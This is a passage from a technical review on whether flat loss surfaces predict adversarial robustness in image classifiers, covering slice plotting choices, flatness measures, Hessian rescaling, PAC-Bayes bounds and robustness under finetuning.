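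Prabhu, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Through Loss Landscape Geometries*, drew filter-normalised slices and were surprised to find that adversarial training did not produce flatter surfaces. Wu, Xia and Wang argue that this study and an earlier one missed the link between flatness and robustness because both reused adversarial images made for the network's original weights, which severely underestimates the adversarial loss at other points on the slice. When they generated new attacks at every step, they found a link between flatness and the gap in robustness between training and test images.

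They are right about the direction of the error, which follows from the definition of a maximum. But that error may not explain the whole disagreement, because the studies asked different questions. Prabhu and colleagues asked whether adversarial training flattens the surface, while Wu, Xia and Wang compared adversarially trained networks with each other. The best way to settle the matter would be to draw both kinds of slice for the same networks.

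### Settings that change the picture

Two people can follow the procedure above and still get different plots of the same network, so a slice is reproducible only if its caption or appendix gives the following settings.

- Batch-normalisation parameters. Li and colleagues hold them constant in their two-direction plots, and Stutz and colleagues also leave them out. These layers also store running averages of the mean and spread of their inputs. If the plotter recomputes the averages for each moved network, they cancel part of the change in the weights, so the plot should state whether this happened.
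- Biases, the constants that a layer adds to its outputs. Li and colleagues keep them fixed. Stutz and colleagues move them and normalise each layer's biases separately from its weights.
- The attack, with its number of rounds, step size and restarts. AutoAttack is no substitute for PGD here. As Stutz and colleagues point out, it stops once it has an adversarial example and doesn't try to maximise the cross-entropy loss.
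- The images. Wu, Xia and Wang's algorithm takes training data, while Wu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, average over the test set. Training has pushed the loss down on the training images only, so the trained weights can sit near the bottom of a valley for those images and partway up a slope for the test images.

The range of α affects how flat a plot looks, since any smooth curve looks flat over a small enough range. The range is also easy to misread. Stutz and colleagues label their horizontal axis from −1 to 1, but they first multiply random directions by 0.5 and directions chosen to raise the loss by 0.025. The right-hand edge of the plot therefore represents a 50% change for random directions and a 2.5% change for loss-raising ones.

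Choosing a vertical scale is harder for adversarial loss than for clean loss. Ordinary training can bring the clean loss on the training images close to zero, so clean slices often have about the same height at the centre. Adversarial loss usually stays well above zero, and its value at the centre varies between networks. In their two-direction plots, Wu, Xia and Wang therefore show |*g*(α, β) − *g*(0, 0)|, the size of the change from the centre. This makes shapes easier to compare but hides the loss at the centre. The absolute value also makes any fall in the loss look like a rise, which could matter on test images, where the trained weights need not be at a minimum.

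The height of the surface can also mislead. Wu, Wang and Chen compared ordinary adversarial training with a method that trains on softened labels, which give some probability to the wrong classes. The softened-label network had the flatter slice and was more accurate under AutoAttack, but its average adversarial loss was higher. They had measured the loss against ordinary labels, and that loss rises when a network is less confident, even if its answer is correct.

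For a finetuned model, there is one more decision to report, which is whether the linear head moves with the encoder. The three options measure different things:

| Weights moved | What a steep slice indicates |
|---|---|
| Head only | The classifier is sensitive to the exact placement of its class boundaries, given fixed features |
| Encoder only | The features drift away from those that the head was fitted to, or become easier to attack |
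| Both | Some mixture of these effects |

One could also move the encoder and then train a new head at every step. This would show whether nearby encoders can still support a robust classifier, which is closer to what someone choosing a pretrained model wants to know. However, it would require a round of SLF for every point on the curve.

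## When do slices mislead, and how is flatness measured instead?

Even a carefully drawn random slice shows little of a loss surface's sharpness, because a network's weights can move in millions of independent directions and the loss may curve sharply along only a few of them.

### What random directions leave out

Curvature is the second derivative of the loss along a direction. Near a minimum, moving a distance *t* along a direction with curvature κ raises the loss by about κ*t*²/2. The eigenvectors of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, are perpendicular directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue κᵢ is the curvature along one of them. If *u* is a direction of length 1 and *u*ᵢ is its component along eigenvector *i*, the curvature along *u* is

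$$\kappa(u) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \kappa_i\, u_i^2$$

The squared components add up to 1, so in a random direction each one averages 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of weights. The expected curvature is therefore the trace (the sum of the eigenvalues) divided by *N*.

Suppose a model has 11 million weights, about as many as a ResNet-18, with curvature 1,000 along ten eigenvectors and none along the rest. A random direction then has an expected curvature of 10 × 1,000 / 11,000,000, or about 0.0009. Since the loss rises with the square of the distance, a step in a typical random direction must be √(1,000 / 0.0009) ≈ 1,000 times as long as a step along one of the ten eigenvectors to raise the loss by the same amount.

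Random slices use long steps. Those of Stutz and colleagues reach an average distance of about 16.6 from the trained weights. At that distance, the loss in the example would rise by about 0.12, as much as it would after a step of 0.016 along a sharp direction. In a real network the curvature changes over such a long step, so these numbers only give a sense of scale.

Averaging more random slices gives a better estimate of the mean curvature but doesn't show how the curvature is distributed. A model with 10,000 directions of curvature 1 has the same trace as a model with ten directions of curvature 1,000. Their averaged slices would look alike, although the sharpest direction in one is a thousand times as curved as the sharpest direction in the other.

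The example is extreme, but real networks also have few curved directions. *Flatness is a False Friend* (Granziol, 2020) showed that the number of non-zero eigenvalues is at most a constant times the number of neurons times the number of classes. This bound is often a small fraction of the number of weights, which would explain why researchers find so many eigenvalues at or near zero.

Random slices can also hide directions in which the loss falls. In *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions*, Böttcher and Wheeler (2022) built an artificial loss with a saddle at its centre, where it curves upwards in 1,000 directions and downwards in 800. Only about 0.5% of 10,000 random two-direction slices showed a saddle. Most looked like a minimum, because the average curvature across all directions is upwards.

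Böttcher and Wheeler found the same thing in trained networks. The largest Hessian eigenvalue of a ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-10 was 5,007.9 and the smallest was −16.4, yet its filter-normalised random slices looked like an ordinary minimum. The smallest eigenvalue of a DenseNet-121, another image network, was −109.1. Moving the weights along the corresponding eigenvector reduced the training loss by more than 90%, but the test loss there was large. Böttcher and Wheeler advise against using the flatness of a random slice as a measure of generalisation. They recommend slices along the eigenvectors with the largest positive and negative eigenvalues.

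An iterative solver can find those extreme eigenvectors from a series of products of the Hessian with a vector *v*. Each product is the gradient of a single number, the dot product of *v* with the loss gradient, so the solver doesn't need the whole Hessian, which for 11 million weights would have about 120 trillion entries.

Measuring curvature with second derivatives works less well for the adversarial loss. The easy version attacks the images once and takes the second derivative of the loss on those attacked images. Like a slice that reuses old attacks, it can understate the curvature but not overstate it.

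### Slices that disagree with robustness

Stutz and colleagues tested whether looking at slices is enough to rank networks by robustness. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with many variants of adversarial training and compared how flat each network's slices looked with its accuracy under AutoAttack. The baseline reached 37.2%. Switching to Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, raised this to 42.5%, while reducing the baseline's batch size from 128 to 8 raised it to 41.8%. Both networks looked less flat than the baseline along random directions, so choosing the flattest-looking network would have selected the least robust of the three.

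How flat a network looks also depends on the kind of direction along which the loss is measured. Wu, Xia and Wang's training method, adversarial weight perturbation, moves the weights a short way in a direction that raises the adversarial loss, then trains the network to do well there too. A network trained this way reached 45.7%. It looked flatter than the baseline along random directions but very sharp along adversarial directions, which are chosen to raise the loss.

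That is surprising, since the method trains against adversarial directions. One possible reason is that Stutz and colleagues trained with steps of 1% of each layer's length, while their adversarial slices extend to 2.5%, so much of the plotted range lies outside the region that training covered.

The height of a surface matters as well as its shape. Late in training, the baseline's adversarial loss on test images rose to about 4, well above the 2.3 of a classifier that gives all ten classes equal scores. A slice doesn't show how much flatness makes up for a higher loss.

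### Average-case and worst-case flatness

Stutz and colleagues replaced visual judgement with two measures. Both start from a neighbourhood of the trained weights *w* that limits how far each layer can move relative to its own length:

$$B_\xi(w) = \{\, w+\nu \;:\; \|\nu^{(l)}\|_2 \le \xi\,\|w^{(l)}\|_2 \ \text{for every layer } l \,\}$$

Here ν is the change to the weights, ν⁽ˡ⁾ is the part of it in layer *l*, and ξ sets the size of the neighbourhood. With ρ again standing for the adversarial loss, the measures are

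$$\text{average-case:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\nu}\big[\rho(w+\nu)\big] - \rho(w)$$

$$\text{worst-case:}\quad \max_{\nu}\ \rho(w+\nu) - \rho(w)$$

where *w* + ν stays inside the neighbourhood. A larger value means a sharper surface, even though both go by the name of flatness. Subtracting the reference loss ρ(*w*) gives two surfaces with the same shape the same value whatever their height. It also means that neither measure can stand in for a measurement of robustness.

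To estimate average-case flatness:

1. Take the first 1,000 test images in batches of 128.
2. For each batch, draw ten random weight changes with ξ = 0.5, moving the same parameters as in the slices.
3. Attack each moved network afresh with PGD-20 and average the losses.
4. Attack the original network with PGD-20 from ten random starts, keep the most damaging result for each image, and subtract the average loss.

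The attack in step 4 is stronger than the one in step 3, so the estimate is probably a little low. The random weight changes add little noise, with a standard deviation of at most 0.3 for almost all models.

Worst-case flatness needs a search over weights and images together:

1. For a batch of 128 images, start from a random change to each image and one random weight change that all the images share.
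2. Compute the gradient of the batch's loss with respect to both, and move both in the direction that raises it.
3. Pull back any colour value or layer that has gone past its limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for twenty rounds, restart the whole search ten times, keep the highest loss and subtract the reference loss.

Much smaller values of ξ are enough here because the loss rises quickly in adversarial directions. The paper's main text gives ξ = 0.00075 and its appendix gives 0.003, so anyone repeating the measurement should try both.

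Measured sharpness also depends on the batch size, because the search fits one weight change to each batch. With fewer images per batch, it can fit them more closely and find a larger rise in loss. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) includes the number of images per batch, *m*, in its definition of sharpness.

They also found that, in a very small neighbourhood, the average-case value depends on the trace of the Hessian, after rescaling for the size of the weights. The worst-case value depends on the largest eigenvalue, but only if the weights are at a minimum. Elsewhere it depends mainly on the slope, because the search for the worst case can go uphill. The slope cancels out of the average because a random step is as likely to go up as down.

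This matters for the flatness values that Stutz and colleagues report, because they measure them on test images, and training doesn't put the weights at a minimum of the loss on those images. A high worst-case value may therefore come partly from slope. Average-case flatness avoids this but has the same limitation as a random slice, because it is essentially the average height of such slices over one range of distances.

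Worst-case flatness is also less stable. When Stutz and colleagues retrained their baseline without changing the method, its worst-case flatness fell from 6.49 to 5.1. The network trained with adversarial weight perturbation scored 2.68, so it was flatter than the baseline by this measure, although its adversarial slice looked very sharp. The measure includes only weight changes of up to 0.3% of each layer's norm, about an eighth of the range in the slice, so both results could be right.

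Average-case and worst-case sharpness can rank networks in opposite orders, even when both are measured exactly. Andriushchenko and colleagues found this when they trained 200 very simple networks on a regression task. Average-case sharpness followed the sum of the absolute coefficients in the fitted model, and worst-case sharpness followed the largest one. Which measure predicts generalisation depends on whether the true model has many important coefficients or only a few.

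### Hessian eigenvalues and rescaling

The largest Hessian eigenvalue isn't enough on its own to measure worst-case sharpness, because rescaling a ReLU network's weights can make it arbitrarily large without changing the network's output. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) shows this by multiplying one layer by α and dividing the next by α, which multiplies those layers' Hessian blocks by 1/α² and α², respectively.

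The two-weight network *a*·relu(*bx*) shows the effect. Suppose the input *x* is 1, the target output is 1 and the loss is half the squared error. At any minimum with positive weights, the largest Hessian eigenvalue is *a*² + *b*². That is 2 for the weights (1, 1) and 100.01 for the weights (10, 0.1), which give the same function.

Dinh and colleagues found similar problems with other definitions of flatness. One measures the highest loss within a fixed distance ε of the weights. If rescaling shrinks a layer's weights to norm ε, a change within that distance can set them all to zero, which makes the network's output constant. Another definition measures the volume of the region around a minimum where the loss stays low. Because the weights can be rescaled without limit, this volume is infinite for every minimum, so all minima count as equally flat.

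So for any network that generalises well, there is another that generalises equally well and is as sharp as one likes. Flatness and generalisation may still be linked among the networks that training produces, but a raw eigenvalue depends partly on how the weights represent the network's function.

Halving or doubling the baseline's convolutional weights, which left the slices of Stutz and colleagues almost identical, changed its largest eigenvalue a great deal.

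| Weights multiplied by | Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | Average-case flatness | Worst-case flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7,936 | 37.2 | 1.36 | 6.50 |
| 1 (original) | 1,990 | 37.2 | 1.21 | 6.48 |
| 2 | 505 | 37.2 | 1.27 | 6.49 |

Doubling the weights should divide the curvature by four, to 498, and halving them should multiply it by four, to 7,960. The measured eigenvalues are close to these predictions. The eigenvalues in the table describe the clean loss and the two flatness measures describe the adversarial loss, but the rescaling argument applies equally to both losses.

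The largest eigenvalue was no better for comparing separately trained networks. It was 540 for the Adam network and 5,773 for a network trained with Entropy-SGD, an optimiser designed to find flat regions. Their accuracy under AutoAttack was almost the same, at 42.5% and 41.4%.

Stutz and colleagues reply to Dinh and colleagues that a relative neighbourhood removes the rescaling problem. If rescaling doubles a layer's weights, it also doubles the distance they may move. Every network in the old neighbourhood then has a counterpart in the new one that computes the same function, so neither measure can change. Stutz and colleagues attribute the small differences in the table to randomness in the measurement.

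This works when whole layers are rescaled, but one can also multiply a single filter by ten and divide by ten only the next-layer weights that use its output. A per-layer limit doesn't adjust correctly for that. Andriushchenko and colleagues set a limit for each weight in proportion to its size, which removes the effect of every such rescaling.

Dinh and colleagues raise a more general objection that no relative neighbourhood fully answers. Describing a network with different coordinates, for instance by storing the cube root of each weight, changes the shape of the loss surface without changing the function that any point on it represents. This matters little when the networks share an architecture and store their weights in the same way, but it makes comparisons across architectures much harder to interpret.

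### Different heads and different score scales

Rescaling the linear head is a different problem because it changes the loss. Doubling the head's weights and biases doubles every class score. This makes the probabilities more extreme but keeps the scores in the same order, so every classification and the true robust accuracy stay the same. The rescaling test in the table doesn't cover this case because it left the head unchanged.

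Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti (2026), in *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models*, give an exact formula that shows how confidence affects curvature. For one image with features φ and class probabilities *p*ⱼ, the trace of the clean loss's Hessian with respect to the weights of the final classifier is

$$\mathrm{Tr} = \Big(\sum_{j} p_j(1-p_j)\Big)\,\|\varphi\|^2$$

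Suppose a ten-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and divides the rest equally. The sum in the formula is about 0.189. Doubling the scores raises the probability to 0.9986 and lowers the sum to 0.0027, which reduces the trace by a factor of 69. A relative measure offsets part of this drop, because the length of the head's weights has also doubled, so a relative step covers twice the distance. The relative trace still falls by a factor of about 17.

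Granziol found a related effect in real networks. Under cross-entropy, solutions with low loss and large weights look flat by Hessian measures. Weight decay keeps weights small, so it should make solutions look sharper even when it helps them generalise. Granziol observed this in several kinds of network on MNIST and CIFAR-100.

For the adversarial loss, larger scores can instead make a network look sharper. Attacks succeed on most test images even against fairly robust networks, and when the network is confidently wrong, the loss is roughly the gap between the highest wrong score and the correct one. If a change to the weights widens that gap from 3 to 4, the loss rises by about 1. With doubled scores, the same relative change widens the gap from 6 to 8, and the loss rises by about 2. Larger scores can make a network look flatter on images it gets right and sharper on images it gets wrong,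 so the overall result depends partly on its robust accuracy.

One remedy, which Andriushchenko and colleagues take from earlier work, is to divide the *K* class scores *f*ᵢ by their standard deviation before computing the loss:

$$\tilde f(x) = \frac{f(x)}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big(f_i(x)-f_{\mathrm{avg}}(x)\big)^2}}$$

where *f*avg is the mean score. Doubling the head then has no effect. The choice can reverse a conclusion. Among ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 to at most 1% training error, the rank correlation between worst-case sharpness and clean test error was 0.30 with this normalisation and −0.36 without it. Normalising also has a cost, since it removes real differences in confidence that contribute to the adversarial loss.

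Newer measures still depend on the model's confidence. In *Flatness After All?*, Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025) propose a "soft rank" of the Hessian, roughly the number of directions with substantial curvature. It captures the expected generalisation gap when a model's confidence matches its accuracy and some further conditions hold. For other models, they claim reliable estimates of the gap only if the model is not overly confident. Networks under attack are often overconfident, as the baseline's test loss of 4 shows.

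A subtler problem is that the same classifier can look sharper without any change in its predictions. Adding the same vector to every class's weights in the head shifts all the scores for an image equally, so the probabilities stay the same. But it can increase the norm of the head's weights, which makes a relative neighbourhood larger. The effect should be small for heads that start from random weights, because cross-entropy training never adds to this shared component, but it could matter for heads built another way.

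These problems affect any comparison of pretrained encoders after SLF. If two heads are trained on the same frozen encoder with different amounts of weight decay, the resulting classifiers will have different score scales and probably different flatness. At a minimum, a fair comparison would fit every head by the same procedure and report flatness with and without score normalisation. Measuring flatness by perturbing only the encoder's weights would not solve the problem, because the fixed head still sets the scale of the scores.

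Even with identical procedures, the head's curvature may reflect how well the features suit the task more than how robust the encoder is. Taleghani and colleagues found that training only the head on a frozen encoder can suddenly increase sharpness, which they attribute to a mismatch between the features and the new task. Their experiments concern clean loss, but an encoder that fits a new task badly could look sharp after SLF for the same reason, however robust its features are.

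## Why might a flatter surface help robustness survive finetuning?

The usual argument is that finetuning changes a model's weights, and on a flat surface the loss rises little when the weights change. This fits full finetuning fairly well, but it doesn't apply to SLF, the setting in which Fan and colleagues plotted their slices of the loss surface, because SLF freezes the encoder. A different argument, which treats changes to an image as changes to the weights, can apply to a frozen encoder.

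### The argument from displacement

Let *w* be the pretrained weights and Δ the change that finetuning makes to them. If the adversarial loss ρ is smooth near *w* and Δ is small, then

$$\rho(w+\Delta) - \rho(w) \;\approx\; g^\top \Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top H \Delta$$

where *g* is the gradient (the slope) of the adversarial loss at *w* and *H* is its Hessian. If pretraining ended at a minimum, *g* is zero and only the curvature term remains. That term is at most ½λ‖Δ‖², where λ is the largest eigenvalue of *H*, so low curvature limits how much the adversarial loss can rise.

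Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, used the same expansion for the clean loss to study catastrophic forgetting, the drop in a network's performance on an old task after it trains on a new one. On two benchmarks built from handwritten digits, the bound correlated strongly with the forgetting they measured.

They also compared two ways of training small networks on a pair of tasks. The "stable" way uses a high initial learning rate that decays, small batches, and dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), all of which tend to produce flat minima. The "plastic" way uses none of these.

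| First task | Second task | Forgetting of the first task |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 1.61 |
| Stable | Plastic | 4.77 |
| Plastic | Stable | 12.45 |
| Plastic | Plastic | 19.37 |

How the network learned the first task mattered most, as the argument predicts. But stable training also keeps the weights closer to zero, which shortens the distance from one solution to the next, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of curvature.

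### A flatter model can lose more

Suppose two pretrained models sit at minima of the adversarial loss, with curvature 1 and 10 along the direction in which finetuning moves them.

| Curvature | Distance moved | Rise in adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If both models move by 0.5, the flatter one loses much less. If the flatter one moves by 2.0 while the other still moves by 0.5, the flatter one loses more. They lose the same amount when the flatter model moves √10 times as far as the other, which is about 1.58 if the other moves by 0.5.

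A flatter model might well move further during finetuning. Dinh and colleagues describe a rescaling that multiplies one layer by *s* and divides the next by *s*. This divides the first layer's curvature by *s*², but finetuning must then move that layer *s* times as far to make the same change to the network's function. With *s* = √10, the curvature falls from 10 to 1, the move grows from 0.5 to 1.58, and the loss rises by 1.25 in both cases, so flatness that comes only from larger weights gives no protection.

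Mirzadeh and colleagues point out that a high learning rate helps a network find a wide minimum on the first task but moves it further from that minimum on the next. They suggest starting with a high rate and lowering it from task to task. A fair test of flatness as a predictor would therefore report how far each model moved during finetuning.

### How well the premises hold

Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the expansion can be badly wrong when the weights move far. They defend it with evidence that the losses of large networks are almost convex near their minima, but that evidence is for the clean loss. The adversarial loss is a maximum over attacks, so it can have kinks where the worst attack changes. For example, if one attack gives a loss of 1 + *w* for some weight *w* and another gives 1 − *w*, the adversarial loss is 1 + |*w*|. Moving *w* by 0.1 from the minimum raises this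 loss by 0.1, compared with 0.005 on a smooth surface of curvature 1. Averaging over many images should soften the kinks, but it's hard to know by how much.

The direction in which finetuning moves the weights matters as much as the distance. Mirzadeh and colleagues treat this direction as random relative to the Hessian's eigenvectors, which makes the trace a better predictor of the rise in loss than the largest eigenvalue. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu, Xia and Wang found that random changes clearly raised a trained network's adversarial loss only when they were as large as the weights. A worst-case change 0.5% as large as the weights raised it far more.

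Finetuning probably lies between these extremes. Its steps follow a gradient, so they aren't random. The sharp directions are largely those that change the network's outputs most on the pretraining images, while finetuning tends to move the weights in directions that change its outputs on the new images. If the two sets of images are similar, these directions should overlap. Finetuning on a similar task may therefore move the weights only a short distance, but in a more harmful direction.

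*PLATE* (2026), which studies forgetting of the clean task, bounds the worst-case loss in terms of the curvature along only the directions that the update may use. It recommends keeping updates out of the sharp directions. A sharp model could then keep its performance without becoming flatter.

Even a perfect guarantee against forgetting would not ensure that robustness transfers, because forgetting concerns only the old task. A model could keep all its robustness on ImageNet and still be easy to attack on CIFAR-10. For the flatness argument to apply to the new task, the adversarial loss on that task would need to be low at the same weights and have a similar shape around them.

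The slope of the adversarial loss is also unlikely to be zero on the new task. With a slope of 1 and a curvature of 1, a move of 0.1 straight uphill raises the loss by 0.1 through the slope and by only 0.005 through the curvature. For small moves, whether finetuning goes uphill or downhill on the adversarial loss therefore matters much more than flatness. AFF is designed to reduce the adversarial loss, while standard full finetuning reduces the clean loss and could raise or lower the adversarial loss.

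The popular explanation of why flat minima generalise well has a similar weakness. In *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023) point out that it treats the test loss as a copy of the training loss shifted sideways, which they see no principled reason to assume. If the two losses differ by an irregular perturbation, the flatter minimum can have the larger gap between training and test loss. The assumption is even harder to defend when the task changes, since a new task usually differs from the old one more than test images differ from training images.

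*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) found that very long pretraining can leave language models fragile to changes in their weights. Its theory implies that the damage is worst when the pretraining and finetuning tasks are misaligned, even with regularised finetuning. The paper concerns ordinary performance, not adversarial loss.

### The encoder does not move under SLF

Under both SLF and ALF, Δ is zero for every encoder weight, so both terms of the expansion vanish however sharp the surface is. The displacement argument therefore can't explain why the encoders that Fan and colleagues compared differed so much in robustness after SLF. The head's weights do move, but the head is new, so it has no robust starting point to stay close to.

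The argument fits standard full finetuning best, which Fan and colleagues left out. Adversarial full finetuning (AFF) also changes the encoder's weights, but most of the final robustness comes from the finetuning itself.

### Changes to an image as changes to the weights

Flatness might still matter for a frozen encoder, because some changes to an image have the same effect as changes to the weights. A network's first layer multiplies the image *x* by a weight matrix *W*. If an attacker adds δ to the image, the result changes from *Wx* to *Wx* + *W*δ. The following change to the weights does the same to the original image:

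$$\Delta W = \frac{W\delta\, x^\top}{\|x\|^2}, \qquad (W+\Delta W)\,x = Wx + W\delta = W(x+\delta)$$

Adding a perturbation δ to an image x changes the first layer's output in the same way as some change to that layer's weights *W*, so later layers receive the same numbers and the loss is the same. The weight change, as a fraction of *W*, is no larger than ‖δ‖/‖x‖. For an image whose colour values have a root mean square of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, an attack that changes each value by at most 8/255 corresponds to a weight change of at most about 6%. If the loss on the clean image stays low under every first-layer weight change up to that size, it also stays low under every permitted attack.

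However, the weight change that reproduces an attack's effect differs from image to image. Suppose *W* = (2, 1) and *x* = (3, 4), so the output *W* · *x* is 10. The attack δ = (0.5, 0) raises it to 11, and so does the weight change (0.12, 0.16). On a second image, (4, −3), the same attack raises the output from 5 to 6, but the same weight change has no effect, because 0.12 × 4 − 0.16 × 3 = 0. Matching the attack on this image requires the weight change (0.16, −0.12).

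A flatness measurement applies one weight change to a whole batch of images, while an attacker chooses a separate δ for each one. A surface can look flat because no single weight change harms many images at once, even if each image has its own small change that would harm it. Wu, Xia and Wang draw the same distinction, calling attacks on images "local" worst cases and attacks on weights "global" ones, and they treat the two as complementary.

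In convolutional networks such as ResNet-18, the first layer applies the same small filters all over the image. Δ*W* usually doesn't have that repeated structure, in which case no change to the filters would reproduce the attack exactly.

One can get around the problem of the shared weight change by looking at gradients. Chen and colleagues build on a result by Ma and Ying, which for a network *f* gives

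$$\|\nabla_x f\|_2 \;\le\; \frac{\|W\|_2}{\|x\|_2}\,\|\nabla_W f\|_F$$

The left side is the output's sensitivity to the image, and the last factor is the output's sensitivity to the first layer's weights. With squared loss and zero training error, the trace of the Hessian is the average, over the training images, of the output's squared sensitivity to all the weights. Squared terms can't cancel each other out, so a low trace limits the output's average sensitivity to small changes in the images, even if each image is vulnerable to a different change.

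The factor ‖*W*‖/‖*x*‖ weakens this link because it varies between networks. Chen and colleagues warn that it can make the correlation between the bound and sharpness positive in some experiments and negative in others. They derived a more stable bound that covers every layer, and found meaningful correlations between sharpness and this kind of sensitivity in 181 pretrained vision transformers. Those models had been trained with cross-entropy, so the researchers used squared loss to calculate sharpness.

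These results concern the clean loss, and Stutz and colleagues argue that we can't expect flatness in the clean loss to correlate with robustness. In the adversarial loss, the image already carries an attack when the weights change, so the weight change acts like a larger perturbation limit. Flatness therefore suggests that the loss rises slowly as attacks exceed 8/255, but it doesn't show that the loss is low at 8/255.

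### Relative flatness and the linear head

The same trick works between the encoder and the head, where the convolution problem disappears. Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, write the features of an image as φ and the head's weights as *w*. For any matrix *A*,

$$w(\varphi + A\varphi) = (w + wA)\,\varphi$$

A single *A* covers all images here, although it changes each image's features differently. From this identity they derive a measure called relative flatness:

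$$\kappa(w) = \sum_{s,s'} \langle w_s, w_{s'}\rangle\, \mathrm{Tr}(H_{s,s'})$$

Here *w*ₛ holds the weights for class *s*, and *H*ₛ,ₛ′ is the block of the clean loss's Hessian for classes *s* and *s*′. A higher κ means a sharper surface, despite the name. Rescaling whole layers does not affect κ, because the products of weights offset the change in the Hessian.

At a minimum of the loss, κ limits how much the loss rises on average when random matrices change the features by a small relative amount. This result assumes that these changes don't alter the correct label. In 110 small networks trained on CIFAR-10, κ correlated more strongly with the gap between training and test loss than four other measures did. The correlation disappeared in synthetic data where small changes to the features could alter the label.

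An attacker looks for the worst change to the features, not an average one. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, therefore let *A* differ from image to image. Let *L* be the most that the features can move per unit of change in the image, and let *r* be a lower limit on the length of the feature vector. At a minimum, and with images scaled to a length of at most 1, an attack of length δ raises the clean loss by at most

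$$\frac{\delta^2 L^2}{2r^2}\,\kappa \;+\; \frac{\delta^3}{24r^3}\,k\,m\,L^6$$

where *k* is the number of classes, *m* is the number of features and κ is measured at that image.

Under SLF, pretraining fixes *L*, while κ depends heavily on the new head. Suppose two encoders have the same *r*, but one has *L* = 2 and κ = 1 and the other has *L* = 1 and κ = 3. Then *L*²κ is 4 for the first and 3 for the second, so the second gets the better bound despite its sharper head. Even when κ is zero, the second term remains, and doubling *L* cuts the attack length the bound covers to a quarter. Walter and colleagues don't intend the bound as a tight practical guarantee, but it suggests that the stability of a frozen encoder's features matters more than the flatness of the head.

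A low κ can also reflect confidence instead of robustness. Walter and colleagues tracked κ, a measure of sharpness, while PGD attacked a ResNet-18 with perturbations of up to 8/255. Sharpness peaked near the boundary between classes, then dropped almost to zero as the network became confident in the wrong class. They call these flat regions the "uncanny valley".

Another experiment flattened networks by multiplying the head's weights by up to 50, and the loss on most images then rose less under a weak attack. But this rescaling, like doubling the head, doesn't change the true robust accuracy.

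### What the PAC-Bayes bound covers

Wu, Xia and Wang offer a theoretical reason to prefer flat surfaces, based on a PAC-Bayes bound. Bounds of this type limit the error of a randomly perturbed model on new data. For this argument, ρ stands for adversarial error, the share of training images that an attack can get misclassified, and ρ_new is the same quantity for new images. With probability at least 1 − *q* over the choice of *n* training images,

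$$\mathbb{E}_u[\rho_{\text{new}}(w+u)] \;\le\; \rho(w) + \Big\{\mathbb{E}_u[\rho(w+u)] - \rho(w)\Big\} + 4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL} + \ln(2n/q)}{n}}$$

The random weight change is *u*, and the term in braces is average-case flatness. KL measures how far the distribution of perturbed weights is from a prior distribution that doesn't depend on the training data. If each weight's random change has standard deviation α‖*w*‖ and the prior is an equally wide Gaussian centred on zero, KL is 1/(2α²). (The paper prints 1/(2α), apparently by mistake.) The last term is then the same for every network, so among networks with equal adversarial error on the training images, flatter ones get better bounds.

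The bound applies to the error of the perturbed network, not the trained one. *Positively Scale-Invariant Flatness of ReLU Neural Networks* (2019) makes this point about a closely related bound and notes that the two errors are close only if the perturbation is small. But a small perturbation makes KL very large. For 11 million weights and a random perturbation half as long as the weight vector, KL is about 22 million. With 50,000 training images, the bound's last term is then about 84, although an error rate can't exceed 1. The perturbation would have to be roughly 42 times as long as the weight vector to bring that term below 1. For a network of this size, the bound gives a reason to think flatness might help but doesn't guarantee it.

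The bound also applies only when the training images and the new images come from the same distribution and one classifier assigns the same set of labels to both. Transfer changes the images, the labels and the head, and the bound has no term for the difference between tasks. Flatness on the pretraining data therefore doesn't guarantee any limit on adversarial error downstream.

One could apply the bound again after SLF, using the downstream training images. If the encoder wasn't trained on those images, only the head's roughly 5,000 weights count towards KL. For 50,000 images and a random change half as long as the head's weight vector, the last term falls to about 1.8, which is still too large to be useful. Even with a tighter bound, flatness would only limit the gap between adversarial error on the downstream training images and on new images from the same task. Adversarial error could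 be high on both, because SLF trains on clean images and doesn't minimize adversarial error.

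## Does flatness track robustness when the task stays the same?

Most studies that measure both flatness and robustness use networks trained and tested on the same task. This is an easier setting for the flatness proposal than transfer, because the data, labels and head stay the same. If the link between flatness and robustness is weak here, we have little reason to expect a strong one after finetuning.

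Some of these studies compare flatness with robust accuracy on test images. Others use the robust generalisation gap, which is robust accuracy on training images minus robust accuracy on test images. The two measures can rank networks differently. A network with 60% robust accuracy on training images and 50% on test images has a gap of 10 points. A network with 85% and 53% has a gap of 32 points but is more robust on test images. Someone choosing a pretrained model cares about robust accuracy on test images, so evidence about the gap is only indirectly useful.

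### Flatness during one training run

Adversarial training is prone to robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy keeps rising on training images after a certain point but falls on test images. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu, Xia and Wang tracked this in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, dividing the learning rate by ten after epoch 100 and again after epoch 150. Robust accuracy on test images peaked at epoch 103 and fell to 43% by the end of training, when it was 84% on training images.

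They plotted slices of the adversarial loss every 20 passes. The surface stayed very flat until the peak, then sharpened as the gap grew. They found the same pattern with two other architectures, two other datasets, other learning-rate schedules, and attacks limited by ℓ2 distance (the Euclidean length of the change to the image).

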